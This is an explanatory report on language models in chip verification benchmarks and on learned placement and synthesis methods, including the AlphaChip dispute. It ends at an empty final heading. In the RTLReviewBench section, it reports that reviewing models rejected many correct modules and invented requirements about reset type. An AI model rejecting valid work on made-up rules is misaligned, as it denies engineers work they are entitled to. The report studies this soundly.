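To prevent respins, a model would have to help find the errors that engineers miss. Verification is mostly reading and writing text and code, so a language model can attempt nearly all of it. Knowing whether to rely on the result is harder, because a test that misses an error passes just as it would if the design were correct.

### The tasks and a benchmark for them

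Engineers begin with a test plan, which lists the behaviours to check and the situations in which to check them. They use the plan to write the testbench, the reference model and the assertions. When a test fails, they work out whether the design, the testbench or the specification is at fault.

*FIXME* (Wan, Wong and colleagues, March 2026) cites a breakdown of verification time that Synopsys published in 2015. Debugging took 36%, testbenches 21%, individual tests 19%, coverage 16% and assertions 4%. If the split is still roughly right, a model that only writes assertions would save little time.

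FIXME is a benchmark of 747 verification tasks based on public designs. The tasks are to answer 149 questions about specifications, write 111 reference models, 158 testbenches and 61 sets of assertions, and fix 268 bugs. Wan and colleagues found over a million public hardware modules but only about 7,000 with a testbench, so models have had few examples to learn from. They reworded the specifications to make memorised answers less useful, and engineers improved the testbenches until they covered more than 90% of the listed situations.

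Ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, had five attempts at each task. On average, they produced valid syntax for 65.7% of the code tasks and solved 38.2% of the tasks. No model solved more than half of the tasks in any group except the questions about specifications. The testbenches they generated ran fewer than half of the lines in the designs.

The original, weaker testbenches had such low coverage that they missed about 30% of the errors when Wan and colleagues used them to check the reference models that the language models wrote.

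On CVDP, the best general model of early 2025 passed 18% of the tasks that ask for verification code. HORIZON later passed all of them, using feedback from the tests that score the tasks. Agents can therefore write verification code that runs and satisfies a benchmark, but these results don't show how many errors the code would catch in a new design.

### AgentDV

*AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a test environment for a whole block. Software controls such a block by reading and writing its registers, and a register map file lists each register's address, starting value and access rules. In AgentDV, an ordinary program computes the expected register values from this map, so the model cannot invent them.

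The model writes a test plan of 10 to 20 items and then one test for each item. A tool runs the tests and lists the lines of the design that none of them reached. The model then writes another test to reach some of those lines, and this continues for up to five rounds. If a test crashes, the model gets one chance to repair it before the program discards it.

The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as percentages. The first five designs come from a verification contest and the other four from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. A UART is a serial port, AES encrypts data, and HMAC computes codes used to check whether a message is authentic.

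| Design | Tests that passed | Lines covered | Branches covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UART | 100 | 88.4 | 92.1 |
| Input/output pins | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Timer | 91 | 97.7 | 100 |
| AES | 100 | 37.0 | 93.1 |
| HMAC | 36 | 61.3 | 93.3 |
| OpenTitan UART | 100 | 76.3 | 90.9 |
| OpenTitan timer | 91 | 82.6 | 100 |
| OpenTitan AES | 55 | 68.6 | 53.3 |
| OpenTitan HMAC | 55 | 58.9 | 72.5 |

A single request to Claude, without the loop, did not produce a usable environment for any of the nine designs. With the loop, each design took about two and a half minutes and cost 11 cents.

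The cryptographic blocks are hard to verify because a useful test has to complete a whole operation. An AES test must load a key and a text, start the engine, wait for it to finish and read the result. AgentDV mostly tests registers one at a time, so it reaches little of the encryption logic. On the smaller AES design, every test passed, but the tests ran only 37% of the lines. Checking the result also requires a reference model to compute the correct encrypted text, because the register map doesn't contain it.

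The pass rate counts the runnable tests that pass on a design with no planted errors, so it measures how well the tests avoid false alarms. A test that checks nothing always passes, and Goli and colleagues do not report how many errors their tests would find.

### An assertion that is subtly wrong

Suppose a specification says that a block acknowledges every request one to three clock ticks later. A model might turn this sentence into either of these assertions:

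```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) req |-> ##[1:3] ack);
assert property (@(posedge clk) req |=> ##[1:3] ack);
```

The first assertion is correct. In the second, `|=>` delays the start of `##[1:3]` by one tick, so the assertion requires an acknowledgement two to four ticks after the request. It rejects a correct design that acknowledges after one tick and accepts a faulty one that acknowledges after four.

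If the block always answers after two ticks, a formal tool will prove both assertions, and the mistake will stay hidden until someone changes the block's timing. The survey *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification* (Liu, Lu and colleagues) lists these two operators among the main difficulties in translating English into assertions. *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes assertions that are stricter than the intended rule, which cause false alarms, from looser ones, which miss errors, and the second assertion above has both faults.

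In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how many design errors model-written assertions catch. Six models wrote assertions for 83 open-source designs from the specifications alone. The researchers kept the assertions that a formal tool could prove on the correct design, then applied them to 20 faulty versions of each design.

GPT-5.2 did well by the usual measures, with valid syntax in about 95% of its sets of assertions and, for an average design, proofs from the tool for 22 of the 30 assertions the model wrote. But the proven assertions caught only 10% of the planted errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average for a single run, 12%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result from combining three runs, 18.5%.

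Many of the assertions were too shallow. The signals in Claude's assertions depended on 66% of the design, but the proofs needed only 23% of it. For example, an assertion that two outputs are never 1 at the same time may be provable from the last few gates, and it doesn't check whether the right output is 1. Newer models probably write better assertions, but a high share of proven assertions would still be weak evidence that they do.

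### ChipArc's acceptance rule

The research centre imec built *ChipArc* so that the model never judges its own work. The model proposes changes to the RTL, and a fixed program called the controller runs the tests and decides whether to keep them. The controller gives each version c a rank r(c). The rank depends first on how far the version gets, from failing to compile to passing every test, and then on details such as the share of tests passed. A new version c′ replaces the best one so far, c*, only if

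r(c′) > r(c*)

If the best version so far passes 20 of 50 tests, ChipArc's controller replaces it with one that passes 30, and then rejects one that passes 25. In the benchmarks, HORIZON's rule records only success or failure, not this kind of partial progress. ChipArc's controller sometimes lets the model continue from a rejected version for a few rounds, but the result still has to beat the best one.

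If the model gets stuck, ChipArc's controller has it start again from the specification. Of 18 cases where the first attempt had failed, restarting solved 12, while using the same budget for more repairs solved five. ChipArc also records which changes helped or failed, and the model can consult records from other tasks. On 33 difficult tasks, consulting these records raised the average number solved from 27.7 to 31.0.

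Using the general model Kimi K3, ChipArc solved 89 of CVDP's 92 agent tasks in each of two runs and 88 in a third, at an average of $1.19 per solved task. With the same model, ACE-RTL averaged 83 solved tasks and MAGE 81. The original ACE-RTL might do better, because the researchers ran it without its fine-tuned generator and with one attempt per task instead of five in parallel.

They then applied the same rule to the layout of a small encryption accelerator, adding synthesis, place and route, and a formal check. The final version needed 68% less area and 83% less energy than the first. The first was a naive design written by a model, so the savings over an expert's design would probably be much smaller.

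The formal check also found an error. After finishing a calculation, the accelerator waited for its start signal to fall before returning to idle. If a new one-tick start pulse arrived during that wait, the accelerator ignored it and kept signalling that it was done. Software could then have mistaken the old result for the new one. The benchmark's tests never produced this timing because they always left several ticks between calculations, and another 24 tests also missed the error. The formal tool found a twelve-step sequence that triggered the error, and an eight-line change fixed it.

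### Designs that passed and were wrong

The imec researchers next checked 448 designs that had passed CVDP's official tests, including those from the larger groups of tasks described earlier. CVDP does not publish correct solutions, so they needed other references. For tasks that involved improving a design without changing its behaviour, they used the original design. For bug fixes in large repositories, they used the file from before the benchmark's makers planted the bug. For some other tasks, they compared two passing designs with each other.

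A formal tool searched for inputs that made a design and its reference differ within 20 clock cycles of a reset. The researchers checked each difference against the specification and counted it only if the design was at fault.

| CVDP tasks | Designs that passed | Compared with a reference | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 agent tasks | 89 | 47 | 4 |
| 302 single-answer tasks | 286 | 123 | 14 |
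| 75 tasks in large repositories | 73 | 46 | 13 |
| Total | 448 | 216 | 31 |

At least 31 of the passing designs, or 6.9%, were wrong. Rerunning the official tests with different random inputs exposed three of them, and comparison with a reference exposed the other 28, or 13% of the 216 designs compared. The true share of wrong designs is probably higher, because more than half of the passing designs had no reference.

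Bug fixes in large repositories had the worst results, with 13 of 46 wrong. One left the original bug in place, so a network receiver marked every valid packet as faulty. Another made a processor stop with an error whenever it stored data at certain addresses. A third only slowed the processor down. Among the single-answer tasks, a stopwatch design had passed by luck and failed with 21 of 40 other sets of random inputs.

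CVDP's tests caught 74% of the small errors that the researchers planted in passing designs, while ChipBench's caught 93%. Some of CVDP's tests held their inputs steady for several ticks or tried only one configuration. Six could not fail, including one that compared its reference model with itself. After the researchers added tests for the errors they had found, ChipArc's score fell from 286 to 275 on the single-answer tasks and from 73 to 64 on the repository tasks.

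### What a 6.9% error rate would mean for a chip

Suppose a chip has 50 blocks and each has a 6.9% chance of containing such a fault, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are free of them is

(1 − 0.069)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03

Only about 3% of such chips would have no faulty blocks, and the average chip would have three or four. For a 90% chance that every block is correct, the fault rate would have to fall to about 0.2% per block.

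This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes that a model wrote every block and that nobody tested the blocks any further. A real team would verify them again, separately and together. Most of the RTL in a large chip is also licensed or reused. If only 12 of the 50 blocks were new and the others had no faults, the chance of a clean chip would be about 42%. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out errors in how blocks work together, and the 6.9% fault rate is a lower bound.

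Whether mistakes are independent matters most. If a model tends to repeat its mistakes, the faults will cluster in some chips and more chips will have none. In the extreme case, where either every block in a chip has the fault or none does, 93% of chips would be free of it. Repeated mistakes are much more dangerous when they occur in both a design and its test.

### When the design and the test share a mistake

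Suppose a specification asks for a counter that "counts to 10 and starts again", and its author meant the ten values from 0 to 9. A model that takes 10 to be the last value will write `cnt == 10` in the design. If it also writes the checker, it will probably write `expected == 10`. The two counters then match on every clock cycle, and the simulation passes with full coverage. This is a common-cause failure, in which the same mistake affects both the design and the check meant to catch it.

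Suppose 10% of designs and 10% of checkers are wrong. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and many of those still produce a mismatch between design and checker. But if half of the design errors come from a misreading that the checker repeats, 5% of all designs are wrong but still pass.

A test written by a model can also reject a correct design. *VHDLSuite* (2026), which covers VHDL, another hardware description language, describes a testbench with one wrong expected value. The design failed until the third round of repairs corrected that value, and then it passed unchanged. An engineer at least sees this kind of error, because the test fails.

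Better models may remove misreadings of the specification more slowly than other errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) sorts 306 faulty designs into those where the model lacked knowledge of Verilog and those where it misunderstood the specification. Larger models and training on RTL reduce the first kind, but misunderstandings are more persistent and would probably also occur if the model wrote Python. Engineers often write reference models in Python, so a language model that misreads a specification may well make the same mistake in the design and the reference model.

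A faulty design can also mislead a model that writes tests for it. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues gave Claude both the specification and a faulty design. This helped Claude write assertions that caught the faults in some designs, but it caught far fewer in larger ones, such as an openMSP430 processor. They attribute this to the model treating faulty behaviour as intended.

### Using independent models

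One remedy is to have different models write the design and the test, as ChipMATE does with two fine-tuned copies of the same base model. Models from different companies should be more independent, but they can still make the same mistakes.

Software engineers tested a similar idea in the 1980s. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) examined whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs written at two universities from one specification. Each program was very reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that two or more failed on the same input far more often than expected if failures were independent.

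*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. The study did not test Verilog, where the overlap may be different.

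*RTLReviewBench* gives more encouraging results for hardware. Twelve models reviewed 114 correct modules and 114 faulty versions, one at a time and without running tools. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Some models invented requirements, for example about the type of reset.

Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict did not help, because at least 93% of modules received the same verdict every time. A vote among three models from different companies was right 97.4% of the time, no better than the best single model. Most of the faulty modules came from older Qwen models, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a strong model notices misreadings it would make itself.

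Models can also check tests that people wrote. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) planted 564 errors in four OpenTitan blocks and found 68 that changed a block's outputs while every test still passed. The checker for one block, a pulse generator, discards any pulse with an unexpected period, so an error in the period can never make a test fail.

A model then received the specification and the recorded signals, but not the RTL, so that it could not treat the code as the requirement. It detected the effects of 55 of the 68 errors. For 41 of them, the system produced an assertion that failed on the faulty design and that a formal tool proved on the original. A new chip has no correct original to check against, so when an assertion fails, an engineer would have to decide whether the error is in the design or the assertion.

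### Proving properties and reviewing them

A formal proof covers every input, so it can catch errors like the accelerator's missed start pulse. But it doesn't show whether the property is the right one. A model that wrongly includes 10 in the counter's range can write the property `cnt <= 10`, and the tool will prove it for the faulty counter.

Some proven properties are useless. Imperial and Zheng (2026), in *SpecAlign*, give the example of a generated assertion that a clock signal has a known value when it rises, which is always true. They also had a language model compare generated assertions with the specification. Of 152 assertions that the formal tool had proved, the model judged that 46 contradicted the specification. These judgements are unreliable, since 23 assertions that the model considered supported by the specification failed on the correct design.

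A proof can also be empty because the assertion applies only in a situation that never arises, as in the earlier example of a counter stuck at 0. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if the formal tool can reach that situation.

A third approach is to let models write the design and the proofs while people review only the properties. People then have much less to read, since the designs in AssertLLM2 average about 2,900 lines and Claude wrote 38 valid assertions for a typical one. A reviewer who knows what the block is for may also notice that "counts to 10" is ambiguous and ask whoever wrote it what it means, which would remove the common cause.

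The reviewer must still spot a misplaced `|=>` and, harder still, notice which properties are missing. Claude's proven assertions caught 12% of the planted errors, so a reviewer could correctly approve every assertion and still miss most of the errors. Reviewing only the properties is most promising where a complete reference already exists, which most new blocks lack. The RISC-V simulator that Verkor's agent used qualifies because people wrote it independently of the agent and many others have tested it.

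### How engineers used AI in 2026

Engineers already use AI widely for parts of verification. In Siemens EDA's survey *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 participants said they had moved beyond evaluating or piloting AI, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across verification. The leading uses were debugging, writing tests and testbenches, and analysing coverage. The benefits participants reported most often were higher productivity and faster debugging.

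The main barriers were integrating with existing tools, data availability and quality, and trusting or explaining the results. Cost was not among them, which fits AgentDV's price of 11 cents per design. Even a cheap test takes up an engineer's time if the engineer has to check that it is correct.

The survey asked about AI for the first time, so it cannot show whether use is growing. Siemens EDA counted older machine learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8% may include many teams that do not use language models. Only 5% of the chip participants in the same survey reported first silicon good enough for production, and wide use of AI has therefore not yet brought an obvious improvement in that rate.

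## Learned methods in synthesis, placement and routing

A learned method for synthesis, placement or routing has to improve on programs that engineers have refined for decades. Researchers have tried using models in four ways. A model can make a design decision, such as where to put a memory. It can predict a slow tool's output, which saves running the tool. It can search for better settings for an existing tool. Most recently, language models have begun to rewrite the tools' code.

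The best-known attempt to use machine learning to make a design decision is AlphaChip, Google's system for placing the large blocks of a chip. Researchers have argued for years about whether it works better than older methods.

### Placement as an optimisation problem

A placer receives a netlist and a rectangle of silicon, and must position all the components so that none overlap, the wires fit between them, and the chip meets its targets for power, performance and area. Besides the standard cells, a design may have a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. Placement is NP-hard, and no known method finds the best placement of every large design in a reasonable time.

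Engineers learn the real length of the wires only after routing, so placers use a quick estimate. The half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) of a net, a set of pins that need connecting, is

HPWL = (max xᵢ − min xᵢ) + (max yᵢ − min yᵢ)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the coordinates of pin i. This is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins. Take three pins at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5). The HPWL is (4 − 1) + (5 − 1) = 7. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, and a junction at (2, 2) reaches the pins with wires of length 2, 2 and 3, so 7 is also the shortest possible connection. If the placer moves the third pin to (2, 3), the HPWL falls to 5. With four or more pins the estimate can be too low, and it never includes the detours that a router makes around crowded areas.

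Minimising wirelength alone would pack the components too tightly to route. Google's placer therefore minimises a weighted cost:

C = W + 0.5D + 0.5G

The placement cost is C = W + 0.5D + 0.5G, where W is the normalised wirelength over all nets, D measures how densely components fill the area, and G measures congestion, the demand for routing space in the most crowded places. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used these weights in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, whose current version dates from late 2025. For one AlphaChip placement of BlackParrot, an open-source four-core processor, they report W = 0.066, D = 0.755 and G = 1.053, so C is 0.970. Wirelength contributes only 7% of this cost, so making every wire a quarter longer would add less than 0.02, and a 4% fall in congestion would more than offset that.

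Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, minimises such a cost by trial and error. It swaps or shifts macros at random and keeps every change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by ΔC, the program still keeps it with probability e^(−ΔC/T), where T, the temperature, falls during the run. The program keeps a change that adds 0.005 to the cost 37% of the time at T = 0.005, but less than 1% of the time at T = 0.001. Accepting some cost increases early in the run lets the program leave a mediocre arrangement that no single change would improve.

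Analytical placers such as RePlAce, from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), move all components at once. They treat the components as electric charges that repel each other while the nets pull them together. These methods became dominant in the 2000s because annealing is slow on large designs.

### How AlphaChip places a block

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2020) described Google's method a year before the better-known version appeared in *Nature*. The method treats placement as a game in which each move places one macro.

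Before placing any macros, a program groups millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the chip area into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns in the experiments. It sorts the macros by size so that the largest are placed first, while there is still room. For each macro, a neural network receives a numerical summary of the netlist, a description of the macro, and a mask that rules out grid cells where it would not fit. The network gives each remaining grid cell a probability, and the program picks a cell and centres the macro on it.

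After placing the last macro, the program positions the clusters of standard cells by treating nets as springs. It then computes the cost of the whole layout, and the reward is the negative of that number. Placing any earlier macro earns 0, so the network must learn from complete layouts which early placements were good. Google trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that predates GRPO. A design with 133 macros and 900 grid cells has up to 900¹³³, or about 10³⁹³, arrangements, so the program can try only a tiny fraction of them.

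Mirhoseini and colleagues explain that the real reward would come from a commercial EDA tool, which takes hours and sometimes more than a day to evaluate one layout. Training needs hundreds of thousands of evaluations, and even 100,000 at five hours each would take 57 years. The method therefore depends on a substitute reward that can be computed in milliseconds and agrees well enough with the final result.

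AlphaChip differs from annealing because Google pre-trains its network on other blocks before using it on a new one. In the 2021 *Nature* paper, Google pre-trained the network on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then ran it on each new block for up to six hours. The paper reported that its layouts for blocks of the TPU, Google's AI accelerator, equalled or beat those of human engineers on all key measures, and beat those produced by annealing and RePlAce.

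### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google published code for its reinforcement-learning method of macro placement in January 2022, but not the TPU designs. The UCSD group behind RePlAce filled in undocumented parts and tested the method on public designs. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that human experts, simulated annealing and a commercial placer from Cadence generally did better than Google's method. In September 2023, *Nature* added a warning to Google's paper and began an investigation.

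Igor Markov, a placement researcher, published the broadest criticism in *The False Dawn* (2023) and *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). The second article combines the UCSD results with an unpublished internal Google study in which a better version of annealing also beat the learned placer. Markov argues there that Google's paper used weak baselines, tested only five TPU blocks and left out steps needed to repeat the work.

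In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the UCSD group had not run their method as published. They also objected that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had not disclosed that he co-wrote the unpublished study. A Google committee had declined to publish that study because it judged that the experiments did not support the claims. The other parties have interests too, since Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean are defending their own method and the UCSD group had created one of the baselines Google said it had beaten.

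*Nature* ended its investigation in 2024, removed the warning and published an addendum. Goldie and colleagues quote one of its editors as saying that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov replies that the addendum addressed none of the main concerns and added results for only one more secret TPU block. He also recounts that a researcher fired by Google alleged fraud in a lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and cite a court declaration that the researcher told a Google investigator he had no evidence of fraud.

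With the addendum, Google released a pre-trained version of the network. Cheng and colleagues used it for their updated, peer-reviewed assessment, which directly tests several of Google's objections.

The 2023 assessment trained the network from scratch on every design. Goldie and colleagues say this removed the method's main advantage, pre-training. On Ariane, a public RISC-V processor, Google's network needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the result it produced in six hours with it. Markov answers that, according to Google's own instructions, training from scratch gave comparable results. In the updated assessment, pre-training helped on larger designs. It lowered the cost for one version of BlackParrot from 1.057 to 0.970, but simulated annealing reached 0.878. On a design with 532 macros, training from scratch failed and the pre-trained network succeeded, though annealing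 again did slightly better.

**Computing budget.** In 2023, the UCSD group used 26 programs to play placement games and eight GPUs, compared with 512 programs and 16 GPUs in *Nature*. The updated assessment used 256 programs and twice the recommended number of training rounds. It still used eight GPUs, as a later Google paper had recommended. On Google's own public test, a 7-nanometre version of Ariane, these runs reached a placement cost of 0.761 (lower is better). Google's best published result was 0.787, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to explain AlphaChip's results there. Annealing reached 0.750 in a fifth of the time, with an estimated wirelength 14% shorter.

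**Initial placement.** Google's preparation step used rough positions from a commercial Synopsys tool to cluster the standard cells. The 2023 assessment found that these positions improved some results by up to 10%, and Markov criticised the *Nature* paper for not disclosing them. Goldie and colleagues removed them for one TPU block and found no loss of quality. Cheng and colleagues have since found the same on a 7-nanometre Ariane, where wires were slightly shorter without the positions. Not disclosing the positions made the paper harder to reproduce, but they do not seem to explain its results.

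Google compared AlphaChip with a version of annealing that could make fewer kinds of moves, and it ran RePlAce on clustered cells, which RePlAce was not intended for. The UCSD group's improved annealing runs 80 searches in parallel and, nine times during the run, replaces the others with copies of the best eight. Goldie and colleagues also object to the comparison with Cadence's placer, because a closed product released later could have borrowed from their work. In response, Cheng and colleagues tested versions 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1 of the placer on Ariane. All three produced similar wirelengths, at least 12% shorter than AlphaChip's. Cadence had offered the placer since 2019, before Google's first preprint.

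Nobody outside Google can repeat the tests on TPU blocks, because the data is closed. Goldie and colleagues point out that the UCSD group's 12-nanometre designs are also proprietary, and say that the group did not share its 45-nanometre netlists despite more than ten requests. A former co-chair of a professional group for design automation told Communications of the ACM that companies can keep their designs secret and still compare methods on open benchmarks. Google has released the pre-trained network, but outsiders cannot tell exactly which circuits it was trained on.

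### A lower cost and a worse layout

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods on three designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Annealing had a lower cost-function value than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven, while AlphaChip had better timing in six. Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine.

The table shows results for MemPool Group, a multi-core design, on ASAP7, the 7-nanometre research process that VerCore also used. This is one of the cases that favoured AlphaChip over annealing. Slack is how early a signal arrives, so total negative slack is the sum of how late signals arrive on failing paths. Values closer to zero are better.

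| Placer | Cost C | Wirelength after routing (m) | Power (mW) | Total negative slack (ns) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.063 | 27.2 | 1,402 | −629 | 113 |
| Simulated annealing | 1.139 | 26.9 | 1,402 | −941 | 10 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.541 | 23.3 | 1,343 | −225 | 1.1 |
| RePlAce | 1.593 | 26.2 | 1,387 | −820 | 0.6 |
| Human expert | 1.614 | 24.6 | 1,354 | −193 | under 12 |

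AlphaChip reached the lowest cost, as it was trained to do, but the human expert's placement had the best timing despite having the highest cost. Part of AlphaChip's problem is therefore the cost function, which simulated annealing also uses.

To measure how well the cost predicts the final chip, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip placements of Ariane and computed Kendall's rank correlation:

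τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

For wirelength after routing, τ was 0.40, meaning that the placement with the lower cost also had shorter wires in about 70% of the 435 pairs. For total negative slack, τ was 0.09, so the lower-cost placement was better in about 55% of pairs, little more than the 50% expected by chance. Replying to an earlier version of this test, Goldie and colleagues noted that machine learning often succeeds with a training target only weakly related to the real goal, and criticised the exclusion of high-cost placements. Excluding them does weaken the correlation, but the correlation among low-cost placements matters most because an optimiser spends its last hours choosing among them.

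AlphaChip was also less predictable than annealing. Nine AlphaChip runs trained from scratch on Ariane averaged a total negative slack of −160 nanoseconds, with a standard deviation of 88. Ten annealing runs averaged −94, with a standard deviation of 33. Even with the same machine, design and random seed, AlphaChip's training sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is that its engineers use the layouts it produces. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in a TPU that went to tape-out in 2020, 15 in the next TPU, 25 in the Trillium TPU and seven in Google's Axion processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips. In a blind study of 20 TPU blocks in May 2020, engineers ranked AlphaChip's placement above one commercial placer's on 13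 blocks and below it on four, with three ties. They ranked it above a second commercial placer's on 15 blocks and below it on one, with four ties. Licence terms prevent Google from naming the two commercial placers.

Markov suggests that Google may have used its own method on unimportant blocks for the sake of using it. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the TPU is worth far more to Google than a research paper, and say they needed a long time to win the TPU team's trust. The layouts were evidently good enough to manufacture, but that does not show that modern annealing or a current commercial placer would have done worse on the same blocks. Google has published no such comparison.

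Both sets of results may be right. Each TPU generation resembles the last, so a network trained on earlier TPU blocks may have an advantage on new ones that it loses on an unfamiliar processor. On public designs, however, the evidence favours the critics. AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours on one version of BlackParrot, while annealing used about 900 and Cadence's placer fewer than three. The final measurements did come from Cadence's routing software, which may suit placements from the same company. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of Google's claims.

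### Smaller circuits at NVIDIA

Learned methods have a clearer record on smaller problems where a program can measure the real objective. NVIDIA's PrefixRL designs adders and similar arithmetic circuits. In binary addition, each position generates a carry, passes on an incoming one or stops it. A circuit can combine this information for neighbouring positions in any grouping and still get the right carries. Combining four positions one after another takes three operations in three rounds, while a tree takes four operations in two rounds, which makes the circuit larger but faster. A 64-bit adder has an enormous number of possible groupings.

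Every legal grouping adds correctly, so a bad choice by PrefixRL makes the adder slow or large but doesn't cause wrong results. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, the reward favours circuits that meet their timing requirements with little area and power. One of the resulting 64-bit adders takes up 25% less area than an equivalent adder produced by standard commercial tools. Bill Dally describes the circuits as "bizarre" and puts their advantage over human designs at 20–30%.

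NVCell lays out standard cells. NVIDIA needs 2,500 to 3,000 new ones for each new manufacturing process. A genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates earlier solutions, proposes a layout for each cell. A rule checker marks violations, such as wires that are too close together, and a learned agent removes them one by one. The agent receives a reward for each violation it clears and a small penalty for each step. Dally says the system does overnight on one GPU what used to take eight engineers about ten months, with cells as good as theirs or better. These are NVIDIA's own figures, but the task is well suited to automation because each cell is small and the checker gives a clear result after every step.

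### Predicting what a slow tool will report

A better cost function would help every placer, whether it learns or not. One approach is to train a model on old placements whose final timing and power are known, so it can predict those results from the placement alone. The model can then score every free grid cell for the next macro. *PPAPlace* (2026) makes such cross-stage objectives differentiable, so a placer can compute which small movements of the blocks should improve the predicted result.

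Timing is the hardest result to predict. Markov describes early timing estimation as an unsolved problem because timing depends on the output of later tools. If two wires need the same gap, the router detours one of them, which slows the path through that wire. An early estimate has to predict which wire will be detoured.

Small errors also add up along a path. Suppose a path has 20 gates, each taking 10 picoseconds including its wire, for a total of 200 picoseconds. If a model underestimates every delay by 5%, it predicts 190 picoseconds. With a clock period of 195 picoseconds, the path appears to meet timing but will fail on the chip. Errors in both directions partly cancel, but a model that was not trained on a certain kind of wire or cell is likely to err in the same direction each time.

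Predictions are still useful for discarding poor candidates. If a predictor cuts 1,000 placements to 20, engineers can run the full tools on those 20, and a wrong estimate usually means only that they miss a better placement.

### Searching for better settings

Synthesis and layout tools have many settings, such as how aggressively to optimize timing or how much empty space to leave between cells. Twenty settings with five values each give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. Engineers traditionally use experience to choose a few dozen to try.

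Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus automate the search for good tool settings. They run the existing tools with several combinations of settings, compare the resulting power, performance and area, and use reinforcement learning or related methods to choose what to try next. Because the learned part only chooses settings and established tools produce every candidate design, the method is easy to adopt. It is probably the most widely used form of learning in chip layout. Synopsys said in 2023 that customers had taken 100 designs to tape-out with DSO.ai, in some cases with up to 25% less power. When Cadence launched Cerebrus in 2021, it claimed up to ten times the productivity and up to 20% better power, performance and area.

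Those are the vendors' best cases, and they depend on how well engineers had already tuned the settings. The search also uses far more computing power than a single run, so a fair test would give an engineer or a simple random search the same number of runs. Independent results on public designs support the general approach. Markov cites a 2024 Chinese comparison of seven placement methods on 20 circuits, in which learned placers did worse than RePlAce and other optimisers. AutoDMP, which automatically searches for good settings for an analytical placer, was one of the better methods.

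A logic synthesis tool improves a circuit in a series of passes, and the best order for these passes depends on the circuit. FlowTune searches for a good order and runs inside ABC, the main open-source synthesis system.

### Rewriting circuits and tools

In 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits a program and keeps the versions that score best. It removed unnecessary bits from the Verilog of a TPU circuit for matrix multiplication. A version of the decade counter with a five-bit `cnt` would contain such a bit, because the top one is always 0. TPU engineers checked the change, and Google planned to include it in a coming chip. But according to DeepMind's paper, the synthesis tools independently made the same improvement, so the manufactured circuit may have gained nothing from it.

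AlphaEvolve worked on programs of a few hundred lines. NVIDIA's SATLUTION applied the same approach to solvers for logical formulas, which run to tens of thousands of lines and are at the core of many formal verification tools. Yu and colleagues report that its solvers beat the human-designed winners of an international competition.

ABC is much larger. The version that Yu and Ren (2026) used for their system ABCEvo in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* has 1.2 million lines of C. They gave one agent the code that orders passes, another the code that restructures logic, and a third the code that chooses library cells. A fourth agent decides which part to change next. All four run on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

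In each cycle, an agent edits its part and compiles the whole tool. The new version of ABC then synthesises a set of test circuits, and an equivalence checker compares each result with the original circuit. If any result is not equivalent, the system rejects the change. Otherwise, it measures the circuits' area and delay and keeps changes that improve them. People wrote a guide to the code for the first cycle and afterwards stepped in only if more than ten attempts in a row failed.

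Yu and Ren report that ABCEvo found improvements beyond the rules that experts had written. It has a practical advantage over a learned placer because it produces ordinary C code that engineers can read and run without a neural network. However, ABCEvo relied on public test circuits, some from the 1980s, and a rule that suits them may not suit a modern chip. The equivalence check covers only those test circuits, so it doesn't prove that the new ABC will handle every other circuit correctly, and the checker is itself part of ABC. A chip company would still have to check each new netlist with a separate tool.

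### Why exact tools still judge the result

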